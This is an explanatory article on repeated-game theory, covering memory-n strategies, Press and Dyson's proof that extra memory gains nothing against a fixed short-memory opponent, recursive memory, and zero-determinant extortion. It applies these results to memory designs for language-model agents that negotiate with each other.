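# Does longer memory or context give AI agents leverage over one another in repeated interaction?

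## Repeated games, memory and what counts as leverage

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on what the others decide, and a repeated game is one that the same players face again and again. Economists use repeated games to study firms that set prices against each other, and biologists use them to study animals that trade favours. Researchers now also run them with AI agents, programs that use a large language model to act on someone's behalf and that may deal with the same counterpart many times. Two such agents are rarely equal. One may have the full record of their dealings while the other has only the last few exchanges, or one may know more about the other's situation or be better at predicting what the other will do. The question is whether such a difference gives an agent leverage, meaning a higher payoff, or more control over the other agent's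 behaviour, as a result of the difference.

### The two games

Most of the theory concerns one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give what they call the "conventional values" for the payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
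|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The usual letters are T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Other numbers work as long as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second inequality makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn each player only 2.5 a round with the payoffs above.

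If the players meet once, A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same goes for B, so both defect and get 1. Repetition changes this because a player can use the current move to reward or punish earlier ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play several rounds and saw them gradually move towards cooperation (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018, *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*). John Nash objected that repeating the game made it a different game.

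Suppose that after every round there is another with probability δ, and that B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. If A always defects, A earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If A always cooperates, A earns 3 every round, which is better if δ is above 1/2. Deterring A from defecting once and then returning to cooperation takes a δ above 2/3, because A earns 5 and then 0 over those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1 can arise in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theory therefore does not determine how two players will split the gains from cooperation, which leaves room for leverage.

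The donation game is a simpler relative of this game. A player who cooperates bears a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c, mutual defection earns each 0, and a lone cooperator loses c while the other player gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, so the ratio c/b summarizes how hard cooperation is to sustain. Payoffs for both games are averages per round over a very long interaction unless otherwise stated.

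### Strategies and what they require a player to remember

A strategy gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every history the player might face. Examples are "always defect" and tit-for-tat. A memory-n strategy bases each move only on the outcomes of the last n rounds. Always defecting needs no memory. Win-stay lose-shift needs one round of memory, because the player repeats the last move if it earned 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. Tit-for-two-tats needs two, because the player defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's past moves. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but win-stay lose-shift isn't, because it also depends on the player's own last move.

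The number of possible strategies grows very quickly with n. One past round has four possible outcomes, which gives 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. Two past rounds have sixteen possible outcomes, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) say this growth is probably one reason researchers have mostly stuck to small n.

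However, the number of rounds a player remembers can understate how long past events affect its choices. Under the strategy known as grim, a player cooperates until the other defects once and then defects for ever. The player needs to remember only the previous round to do this. It cooperates only if both sides cooperated in that round, so after the other's first defection, its own defection in each round leads it to defect in the next.

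A fixed strategy is a rule that stays the same for the whole interaction, though the moves it prescribes may depend on history or chance. A player who uses tit-for-tat throughout has a fixed strategy, while one who switches to another rule after disliking the results is learning. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. Against tit-for-tat in a very long game, always cooperating earns 3 a round, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 2.5, and always defecting earns barely more than 1. Always cooperating, which requires no memory, is therefore a best response here.

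A player with a short memory may be unable to use the best reply to some opponents. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls a set of strategies best-reply-complete if it avoids this problem, meaning that every strategy in the set has a best reply that is also in the set. If both players must choose from such a set and one plays a fixed strategy, the other loses nothing by being limited to the set.

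In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard example is matching pennies, in which both players show a coin, and A wins B's coin if the faces match and loses its own if they do not. The minimax value of such a game is the average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising well. In matching pennies it is 0, because a player who shows heads and tails with equal chance breaks even on average, however much the opponent remembers. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because the two players' payoffs in a round can total 6, 5 or 2. An agent can therefore gain without the other losing, and it can also finish ahead of the other even when both have low payoffs.

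### Memory, context and modelling depth

People who say one agent "knows more" than another often conflate differences in memory, context and modelling depth. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate the price of the same part every month. Memory is how much of their shared past can affect an agent's next move: the buyer's agent might have two years of offers on file and the supplier's agent only last month's. Context is what else an agent knows, such as the supplier's production costs or how the supplier has treated other customers. Modelling depth is how far an agent represents the other's learning or reasoning, including how the other models it. Of two buyer's agents with identical files, one might simply adjust its orders to the supplier's prices, while the other works out that the supplier's agent drops its price after two refusals and refuses twice on purpose.

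Press and Dyson distinguish how deeply a player models its opponent from how much it remembers. They contrast an "evolutionary" player, who adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the opponent's score or strategy, with a player who has a "theory of mind" and so assumes that the opponent has its own strategy and can change it in response. Both players may remember only one round, which is also enough memory to play the paper's zero-determinant strategies, with which a player can force a fixed relation between the two scores.

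The distinction has a counterpart in how engineers describe language-model agents. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's action as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what the agent observes, m is what it retrieves from memory, and Q is the task description. What the agent observes depends on the part of the interaction history visible to it. Differences in memory and context are differences in these inputs, while modelling depth belongs mostly to π, the policy that turns inputs into an action. An experimenter can shorten an agent's memory by deleting lines from a prompt, but changing its modelling depth usually means using another model, training it differently or altering how it reasons, which changes much else as well.

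### What a language-model agent remembers

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can use earlier interactions only if they are included in the text it receives, and the context window limits the length of that text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and gives its size as a million tokens (word fragments) for the company's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. If recording a round of the prisoner's dilemma takes twenty tokens, a million tokens can hold 50,000 rounds.

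In experiments with simple games, the context window seldom limits memory, because researchers set the limit themselves. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies history length, the number of past rounds whose decisions the agent can still see, from 0 to 80 in games of up to 500 rounds. History length is the closest equivalent to the n of a memory-n strategy, but it is only an upper bound, since a model that can see 80 rounds may respond only to the last two. A model may also fail to use the record it has because of "context rot", which *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes as a decline in recall accuracy as the number of tokens in the window grows.

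Outside the laboratory, documents, tool results and the model's own reasoning fill the context window much faster than game moves do. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) surveys the remedies. The crudest is a sliding window that keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest, which makes the agent close to a literal memory-n player. Another is a running summary that repeatedly condenses older exchanges. Each pass can lose rare details. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third.

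An agent in a repeated game that kept only a summary such as "cooperated in 80 of the last 100 rounds" would lose the order of the moves. That loss may be serious. In evolutionary simulations, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised cooperation among players who responded to the sequence of the other player's moves, but not among players who only counted them. These players followed simple probability rules, so the result gives reason to be wary of summaries but doesn't show how summaries affect language models.

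A searchable archive avoids the loss by storing full records outside the window and fetching some of them when needed. MemGPT, one of the systems Du describes, combines the context window with a searchable database of past exchanges and a larger archive. An agent that has stored the whole history of a relationship can still act without the record that matters, because a search for similar records may miss it. Even so, Du reports that an agent that manages its memory completed over 80% of tasks on the benchmark MemoryArena, compared with about 45% for one that relies on long context alone. The benchmark uses linked tasks spread over several sessions, but the agent doesn't face an opponent.

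Several copies of an agent can also read and write the same records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that persist between sessions and that several agents can share, with separate permissions for reading and writing. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a companion feature, "dreaming", that reviews past sessions and extracts patterns that a single agent could not see. Shared records like these make memory harder to distinguish from context. A supplier might be dealing with one copy of a buyer's agent for the first time, while that copy could already have a file on the supplier's dealings with hundreds of other copies.

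### Three tests of leverage

An agent that remembers more than its opponent might earn more than the opponent (relative gain), earn more than it would if the two had equal memory (own gain), or change what the opponent does (influence). These outcomes do not always occur together, as a small example with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows.

Suppose A remembers the last round and B remembers nothing. B's moves cannot depend on what A did, so B can neither reward nor punish A, and A does best by defecting every time. If B cooperates in one round out of ten, A averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and B averages 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A's lead does not come from its memory, since always defecting requires none. If B also remembers one round and both play tit-for-tat, each earns 3 per round, more than twice what A earned when only A had memory.

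"Equal memory", however, can mean either raising the opponent to the agent's level or lowering the agent to the opponent's, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.2. Two players kept trying random new strategies from the set that their memory allowed, and tended to adopt those with higher payoffs. A player with one round of memory averaged 0.240 against a player with none, who averaged 0.177. Two players with one round each averaged 0.478 apiece, and two players with no memory averaged 0.040. The player with the longer memory therefore earned six times as much as it would have if neither player had memory, but only half as much as if both had one round. A gain that comes from the difference in memory, and not merely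 from having a memory, has to appear in both comparisons.

Outscoring an opponent is, on its own, weak evidence of leverage. A player who always defects never earns less than the opponent, and this strategy requires no memory or insight. Hilbe and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat had the highest average score in political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament without outscoring any individual opponent. They also describe experiments that matched people with either an extortionate program or a generous one. The extortionate program outscored every human it faced, but the generous one earned more on average because people cooperated with it more readily.

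An agent can influence its opponent without outscoring it. If B plays tit-for-tat and A adapts to raise its own payoff, B's strategy leads A to cooperate, and both earn 3. Influence can also come from sources other than memory. In another experiment that Hilbe and colleagues report, one randomly chosen participant could replace a partner every ten rounds, and the replaced player then earned nothing for a while. Participants with this option got their partners to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves. Experiments have to hold such advantages constant to show that memory, context or modelling depth causes a similar effect.

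### The bridge player's advantage

Intuitively, the agent with the better memory should come out ahead. Press and Dyson illustrate this with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has the advantage over one who remembers only the last trick. Some evidence from repeated games also supports the intuition. Schmid and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to memorise something else while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell back on simpler strategies and did worse.

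In bridge, though, a card that has been played is gone, so the past limits what can still happen, and a player who remembers it knows more about the remaining hands. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round offers the same moves and payoffs, so the past matters only through its effect on the players. If the opponent's next move depends only on the last round, it is not obvious what a player would gain from remembering earlier ones. Press and Dyson bring up bridge to reject the comparison, and they prove that extra memory gains a player nothing against a fixed short-memory strategy.

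## Why extra memory gains nothing against a fixed short-memory strategy

### The proof

Suppose player X remembers only the last round and never changes strategy, while player Y remembers more. X cannot react to anything before the last round, so if Y bases a move on something that happened ten rounds ago, X might as well be seeing a random choice. Y could have had the same effect by tossing a suitably weighted coin. Press and Dyson, who prove this in an appendix, call Y's use of a longer history "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

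To illustrate the proof, suppose X and Y play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. X cooperates with probability 3/4 if Y cooperated in the last round and with probability 1/4 if Y defected. Y plays tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after X defects twice in a row.

Average payoffs depend only on how often each of the four possible outcomes of a round occurs. It is therefore enough to find a memory-one strategy for Y that produces the same four frequencies. Press and Dyson split the history before each round into H₀, the part that both players remember (here the last round), and H₁, the older part that only Y remembers. The players move at the same moment, so given the history their choices are independent, and the probability of a pair of moves is the product of two probabilities. X's probability depends on H₀ alone. Now average over all histories, weighting each by how often it occurs.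 X's probability is the same for every H₁, so it can come out of the sum over H₁:

frequency of a pair of moves = Σ over H₀ of P(H₀) × P(X's move | H₀) × [ Σ over H₁ of P(H₁ | H₀) × P(Y's move | H₀, H₁) ]

The square brackets contain the probability of Y's move, averaged over everything X has forgotten. That average depends only on H₀, so it is a memory-one strategy. Press and Dyson call it the marginalized strategy, after the statistical term for averaging a variable out.

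With the two players above, both cooperate in 65% of rounds, only Y cooperates in 25%, only X in 5% and neither in 5%. The last round usually determines Y's next move. Y cooperates if X cooperated, and defects if both defected. If only Y cooperated, Y's next move also depends on the round before. In 80% of these cases X had cooperated in that earlier round, so Y cooperates again, and in the other 20% Y defects. The equivalent memory-one strategy cooperates with probability 4/5 after a round in which only Y cooperated, and otherwise does the same as tit-for-two-tats. It produces the same four frequencies, so with either strategy Y earns 1.2 a round and X earns 2.

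This argument has a gap, because it takes the frequencies of H₀ as given, and a new strategy for Y might change them. Press and Dyson fill this gap in a second appendix, which deals with a Y who changes strategy from move to move. Over a long game, the number of rounds with a given outcome equals the sum, over the outcomes that can precede it, of the number of times each occurred multiplied by the average probability of moving from it to the given outcome. The averaged strategy has exactly those average probabilities, so the old frequencies also solve the equations for its long-run frequencies. Sometimes the equations have several solutions, and Y must then also choose an opening move that leads to the old frequencies. For example, two tit-for-tat players can cooperate, defect or alternate forever, depending on how they start.

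Y cannot know the averages before the game begins. The 4/5 depends on X's strategy as well as on tit-for-two-tats. Against an X who tossed a fair coin every round, it would be 2/3. Press and Dyson accept that Y would have to play or simulate the game to find the number. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, argues that this doesn't matter, since a shorter strategy that would have led to the same play existed all along, even if nobody knew which one it was. That argument holds for the theorem, which concerns which payoffs are possible, but it doesn't help a player who has to choose a strategy in the first round.

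For every longer-memory strategy Y could use against X, some memory-one strategy gives Y the same payoff, so Y's best memory-one strategy does as well as its best strategy of any length. X's payoff and rate of cooperation also stay the same, so the extra memory gives Y no higher payoff, no greater advantage over X and no more influence on X's behavior. Press and Dyson therefore needed to consider only memory-one opponents when they worked out their extortionate strategies.

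### How little Y needs to remember

In the example, Y needs no memory. Let y be the long-run share of rounds in which Y cooperates. X's rate of cooperation is then 3/4 × y + 1/4 × (1 − y) = 0.25 + 0.5y. Y receives 3 whenever X cooperates and loses 1 whenever Y does, so Y earns 3 × (0.25 + 0.5y) − y = 0.75 + 0.5y. X earns 3y − (0.25 + 0.5y) = 2.5y − 0.25.

| Y's strategy | Rounds Y must remember | y | Y earns | X earns |
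|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Cooperate at random in nine rounds out of ten | 0 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Each time Y cooperates, it loses 1 point and raises the chance that X cooperates in the next round by 1/2, which is worth 1.5 points. The net gain is 0.5 in any round, so Y cannot benefit from timing its cooperation and should always cooperate. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) prove the general version in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the player's own move and another that depends only on the opponent's, as in the donation game. Against a reactive player in such a game, who responds only to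 the opponent's last move, any opponent with a finite memory could instead choose moves at random, at the same frequencies, without changing either player's payoff.

Y's best reply leaves Y one point behind X. Y could finish ahead by defecting more than half the time. Always defecting would give Y its largest lead, one point, but would lower Y's own score by 0.5 points a round.

The best reply also depends on how likely the game is to continue. If it continues after each round with probability δ, Y gives up 1 now for an expected 1.5δ in the next round, which is worth it only if δ is above 2/3. Below that, Y should always defect.

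### Factors and recursive memory

Instead of remembering a fixed number of rounds, a player with limited memory might keep a running score or remember whether the opponent has ever defected. In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) cover all such cases by studying when it helps to be "cleverer" than one's opponent. They describe a player's memory by a function φ, called a factor, which maps each history to what the player retains of it. A factor-based strategy chooses moves, or probabilities of moves, from φ(history) alone. If φ keeps the last n rounds, the result is a memory-n strategy. If φ gives the current state of an automaton (a strategy written as a finite set of internal states with rules for moving between them), the result is the automaton's strategy.

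A factor is recursive if a player can always update it from its previous value and the latest round, without going back to older rounds. In symbols, there is a function g such that

φ(a₁, …, aₜ) = g( φ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), aₜ ),

where aₜ stands for both players' moves in round t. Remembering the last n rounds is recursive, because the player adds the newest round and drops the oldest. So is an automaton, by construction. If recall varies over time, it can lengthen by at most one round per round, since a player who has forgotten something cannot get it back.

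Levínský and colleagues prove that if X's strategy uses a recursive factor, Y has a best reply that uses the same factor and doesn't require randomising. Their proof treats X as part of Y's environment, which turns the game into a Markov decision process, a decision problem for one person. The state of the process is the content of X's memory. It fixes the probabilities of X's next move, and therefore Y's expected payoff from each choice. Because the factor is recursive, the state and the moves in the round also determine the next state. Blackwell and Derman had shown in the 1960s that such a problem has an optimal rule that assigns one move to each state, so Y only needs to keep track of what X remembers. Against an automaton with k states, Y has a best reply that is also an automaton with k states.

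A small example of theirs shows that the result can fail without recursiveness. In each round X decides whether to give Y one point, and Y presses one of two buttons. X gives a point in round 2 if Y pressed the left button in round 1, gives a point in round 4 if Y pressed the right button in round 3, and gives nothing in any other round. X's factor has two values, "give" and "don't give". It is "don't give" before both round 1 and round 3, but pressing the left button changes it to "give" only in round 1, so the factor isn't recursive. If Y knows only this factor, Y cannot tell round 1 from round 3 and must press left with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, Y collects one point on average (ignoring discounting). If Y can also count rounds, Y can collect two points by pressing left in round 1 and right in round 3.

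### Matching both players' payoffs

A best reply concerns only the most Y can earn, but Y might have other aims, such as finishing ahead of X. A learning player will also try many strategies that are not best replies. In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) therefore define payoff-completeness in addition to best-reply-completeness. A set of strategies is payoff-complete if, whenever X uses a strategy from the set, Y can replace any strategy with one from the set without changing either player's payoff.

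They prove that recursiveness is enough for this too, as long as X's factor depends on a bounded number of recent rounds, even if Y's original strategy has unlimited memory. The replacement gives the same payoffs for any payoff table, and the theorem applies to players who discount the future, whereas Press and Dyson dealt only with long-run averages. Y can find a best reply that stays optimal from any point in the game onwards, but the strategy that preserves both payoffs may depend on when Y makes the switch.

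In one of their examples, X remembers only how many players cooperated in the last round, not which ones. X always cooperates if both did, cooperates with probability 1/4 if one did, and never cooperates if neither did. Y treats the two kinds of one-sided round, where only one player cooperated, differently. Y always cooperates if only X cooperated, and cooperates with probability 1/4 if only Y did. In this match, X is the cooperator in a quarter of the one-sided rounds, so Y could instead cooperate with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16 after every one-sided round without changing either player's payoff. The calculation is the same as for tit-for-two-tats, although here X lacks a detail of the last round rather than an earlier round.

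Y needs to remember the same things X remembers, which for a reactive X are Y's own moves. LaPorte and colleagues give an example in the same donation game as before (b = 3, c = 1). X cooperates for certain if Y cooperated in both of the last two rounds, with probability 0.85 if Y cooperated in one of them, and never if Y cooperated in neither. If Y looks only at X's last two moves, it can earn at most 2 a round, the payoff from full cooperation. Y can earn more by remembering only its own last move and doing the opposite each round. It then always has exactly one cooperation in the last two rounds, so X cooperates 85% of the time and Y earns 3 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 2.05 a round.

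### When Y can remember less than X

In the worked example, X looked back one round and Y needed no memory. In the last example, X looks back two rounds and Y needs only one. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove more generally that if the stage game is additive and X reacts to Y's last n moves, Y has a best reply that depends only on Y's own last n − 1 moves.

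The proof works by cutting loops. By the earlier theorem, Y has a best reply that involves no randomness and depends only on its own last n moves. Any such strategy eventually repeats the same sequence forever. Suppose that against the two-round X above, Y repeats the loop cooperate, cooperate, defect, which earns about 2.033. Y can't continue this loop by remembering only its last move, because the first cooperation is followed by another and the second by defection. But Y can cut the loop after each cooperation and rejoin the ends to make two shorter loops, one in which it always cooperates, earning 2, and one in which it alternates, earning 2.05. In an additive game, the original loop's payoff is the average of these two, weighted by their lengths: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 2.05 = 2.033. At least one of the shorter loops must therefore do as well as the original. Y can keep cutting until remembering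 its last n − 1 moves is enough to continue the loop.

The theorem also makes it easier to check whether a strategy is in equilibrium with itself. To check a reactive strategy that looks back three rounds, researchers have to compare it with 16 alternatives instead of 256.

Both conditions are necessary. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not additive, because the payoffs when only one player defects (5 and 0) sum to 5, while the other two (3 and 1) sum to 4. Suppose X always cooperates after Y cooperates, and cooperates half the time after Y defects. Y earns an average of 3 per round by always cooperating or by always defecting. If Y alternates, X is certain to cooperate in the rounds when Y defects, and cooperates half the time in the rounds when Y cooperates, so Y averages (5 + 1.5)/2 = 3.25. Without memory, Y can at best randomise between the two moves, which earns at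 most 3.125. Y therefore gains from remembering one round, even though X looks back only one round.

The result also fails if X takes its own past moves into account. In the donation game, suppose X cooperates only after a round in which X defected and Y cooperated. Y's best plan is to alternate between cooperating when X defects, which loses 1, and defecting when X cooperates, which gains 3. This earns an average of (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 a round. A Y that ignores the past and cooperates with some fixed probability earns at most about 0.54. To do its best, Y therefore needs as much memory as X, but no more.

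### The premises

The most restrictive premise is that X's strategy is fixed. If X revises its strategy after disappointing results, Y's moves influence which strategies X will use later, and the theorem doesn't apply. Schmid and colleagues found that when both sides learn, players with the smaller set of strategies sometimes do better. One could treat X's way of learning as part of a larger fixed strategy whose memory includes everything X has learned so far. Levínský and colleagues' theorem would then apply again if that memory were recursive, but the memory would no longer be short.

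Y must also know X's strategy, or have unlimited time to find it out. In the worked example, Y should always cooperate because doing so raises the probability that X cooperates by 1/2, which is above the break-even point of c/b = 1/3. Against an X who cooperates half the time whatever Y does, Y should always defect. Y can tell these two opponents apart only by observing how X responds, which requires a record of past rounds. The payoff Y loses while finding out doesn't affect its average in an infinitely long game without discounting, but it does in a game of twenty rounds. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) simulated evolution among 164 strategies and found that sophisticated players with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player matches, possibly because memory helps against unknown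 opponents. *Reply to Sacco* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar reservation about completeness. A set of strategies can contain a best reply to each of its members even though no single strategy in the set does well against a mixture of opponents.

The premise that the stage game stays the same can be relaxed. Levínský and colleagues and LaPorte and colleagues both allow the payoffs and available moves to change from round to round, provided that both players can see the current state of the game. Bridge doesn't meet this condition, because some of the cards still in play are hidden. Two agents who negotiate every month wouldn't meet it either if this month's best price depended on deliveries that only one of them had on record.

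Finally, X's memory must be recursive, and Y must be able to work out what it contains. Every strategy that depends on the last n rounds meets this condition if its memory includes all n rounds, but it can fail if we count only what X uses. There are about ten billion ways to sort two-round histories into groups that a player treats alike, and LaPorte and colleagues report that only 78,721 are recursive. They add that splitting the groups further can make any of the others recursive, so Y never needs more than the full n rounds, though it may need more than X uses.

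### Whether language-model agents have recursive memory

The definition of recursiveness in these theorems applies to the kinds of memory that engineers give language models, although the theorems don't refer to language models. A sliding window that keeps the last n turns is recursive. A running summary is also recursive if the agent writes each new summary from the old one and the latest exchange. The summary is then φ, and summarising is g. It doesn't matter how much detail the summary loses, because X cannot react to lost details.

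However, language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same exchange can lead to different summaries. The automata that Levínský and colleagues study may choose their moves at random, but they change state by a fixed rule, so Y can always calculate the state from the moves it has seen. Suppose instead that X's summary mentions Y's defection only half the time. Y can't see the summary and has to infer what it contains from X's later behaviour. Y may then gain by remembering more of X's past behaviour than X does, even if X's way of writing summaries never changes.

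A small change in what the agent sees can also determine whether extra memory helps. A prompt that gives the total number of times the other player has cooperated and the number of rounds so far is recursive, but one that gives only the number of cooperations in the last two rounds is not, because updating that count requires knowing which move is about to drop out of it. The two-round X from the donation game needs only such a count. If Y also sees only the count of its own recent cooperations, it cannot alternate reliably, because a count of one doesn't show whether it cooperated in the first round or the second. Its best option is to defect when the count is two and cooperate otherwise, which produces the loop that earns 2.033. A Y that remembers its own last move earns 2.05. The gain is tiny here, but in the button example the better-informed player earned twice as much.

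Retrieval from an archive is the clearest case of memory that need not be recursive. Suppose a supplier's agent looks up its most recent negotiation over whichever part the buyer wants. In October it may read a record from February that was not in its context in September, so September's context and the latest exchange don't determine October's context.

This doesn't always give the buyer an opening, because recursiveness is sufficient for the theorems but not necessary. If X always retrieved only the round before last, the odd and even rounds would form two separate games, and a Y who saw the same record could do as well as anyone. But if what X retrieves depends on the content of the exchange, Y may be able to influence which old records X reads, and Y would need to know what is in the archive to do that. The whole archive is recursive, since each round adds a record. Y therefore has a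 best reply based on the whole archive, but may not have one based only on the few records X reads before each move.

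## Extortion: how a player with one round of memory can set the terms

Since extra memory gains Y nothing against a fixed memory-one strategy, X can choose such a strategy without worrying about how much Y remembers. Some of these strategies let X decide what Y will earn, or ensure that X's own gain from cooperation is always, for example, three times Y's. Press and Dyson call them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the algebra. Press found them by accident, according to Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of their paper. A search program kept crashing because it was built on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects the player's own score, which was false at some points.

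### The determinant

X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ if both players cooperated in the last round, p₂ if only X did, p₃ if only Y did and p₄ if neither did. Y's probabilities, q₁ to q₄, are defined the same way from Y's side, so q₂ applies if only Y cooperated and q₃ if only X did. These eight numbers give the chance of moving from any outcome to any other. For example, mutual cooperation continues for another round with probability p₁q₁. The game is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, and in a long game each outcome normally settles at a fixed frequency.

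Let f be any quantity with a value for each outcome, such as X's payoff (3, 0, 5, 1). Press and Dyson show that the long-run average of f is D(f)/D(1), where D(f) is the determinant of the four columns below and D(1) is the same determinant with 1 in place of each value of f.

| Last round | Depends on both | Depends on X only | Depends on Y only | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
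| Only X cooperated | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| Only Y cooperated | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| Neither cooperated | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. X controls one column entirely. Suppose X takes some combination of the two payoffs, α × X's payoff + β × Y's payoff + γ, as f, and sets its four probabilities so that its own column equals f. D(f) is then zero whatever Y does, so the long-run scores satisfy

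α × X's score + β × Y's score + γ = 0.

X has forced a straight-line relation between the two players' scores. Y also controls a column and could do the same to X. Some lines are impossible because the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

### Extortion by a factor of three

To extort, X chooses the line

X's score − 1 = χ × (Y's score − 1).

Mutual defection earns each player 1, so the equation compares the players' surpluses over mutual defection. The extortion factor is χ. For χ = 3, Press and Dyson give the strategy p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The next table shows why it works. The last column is X's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if X cooperated in this one.

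| This round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's | Change in X's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 − 1 = −4/26 |
| Only X cooperates | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 − 1 = −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 1/26 of the one before it. Over a whole game, the expected changes in the last column add up to X's probability of cooperating at the end minus its probability at the start, which must be between -1 and 1. In a long game, their average is therefore practically zero, and so is the average of the column before it, X's surplus minus three times Y's.

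*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) uses this argument to prove the relation without determinants. The argument also covers cases where the determinant formula fails because D(1) is zero, as when both players use tit-for-tat. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) extends it to show that the total deviation stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. In this example, X's expected total surplus stays within 26 points of three times Y's, even if Y uses the whole history of the game or plays so that the average scores never converge.

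If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. X then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. The surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, which is the promised ratio of three to one. The ratio is the same for other strategies that Y might use:

| Y's strategy | X earns | Y earns | X's surplus | Y's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
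| Toss a fair coin | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X can ask for more than a factor of three, but each further increase adds less to X's score. At a factor of ten, the best scores are about 4.1 for X and 1.3 for Y. As the factor grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, and in that limit Y has no reason to cooperate. A factor of one is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

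### Setting the other player's score

If X leaves its own payoff out of the line (α = 0), it fixes Y's score whatever Y does. Such strategies are called equalisers, and with the usual payoffs X can choose any score for Y from 1 to 3. In Ueda's example, X sets Y's score to 2. X cooperates with probability 2/3 if Y cooperated in the last round, with probability 1/3 if neither did, and never if only X did. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two-thirds of the time and Y earns 2/3 × 3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates a quarter of the time and Y earns 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. X's own score still depends on Y. It is 3.67 if Y always cooperates and 0.75 if Y always defects. Press and Dyson show that X cannot fix its own score in this way.

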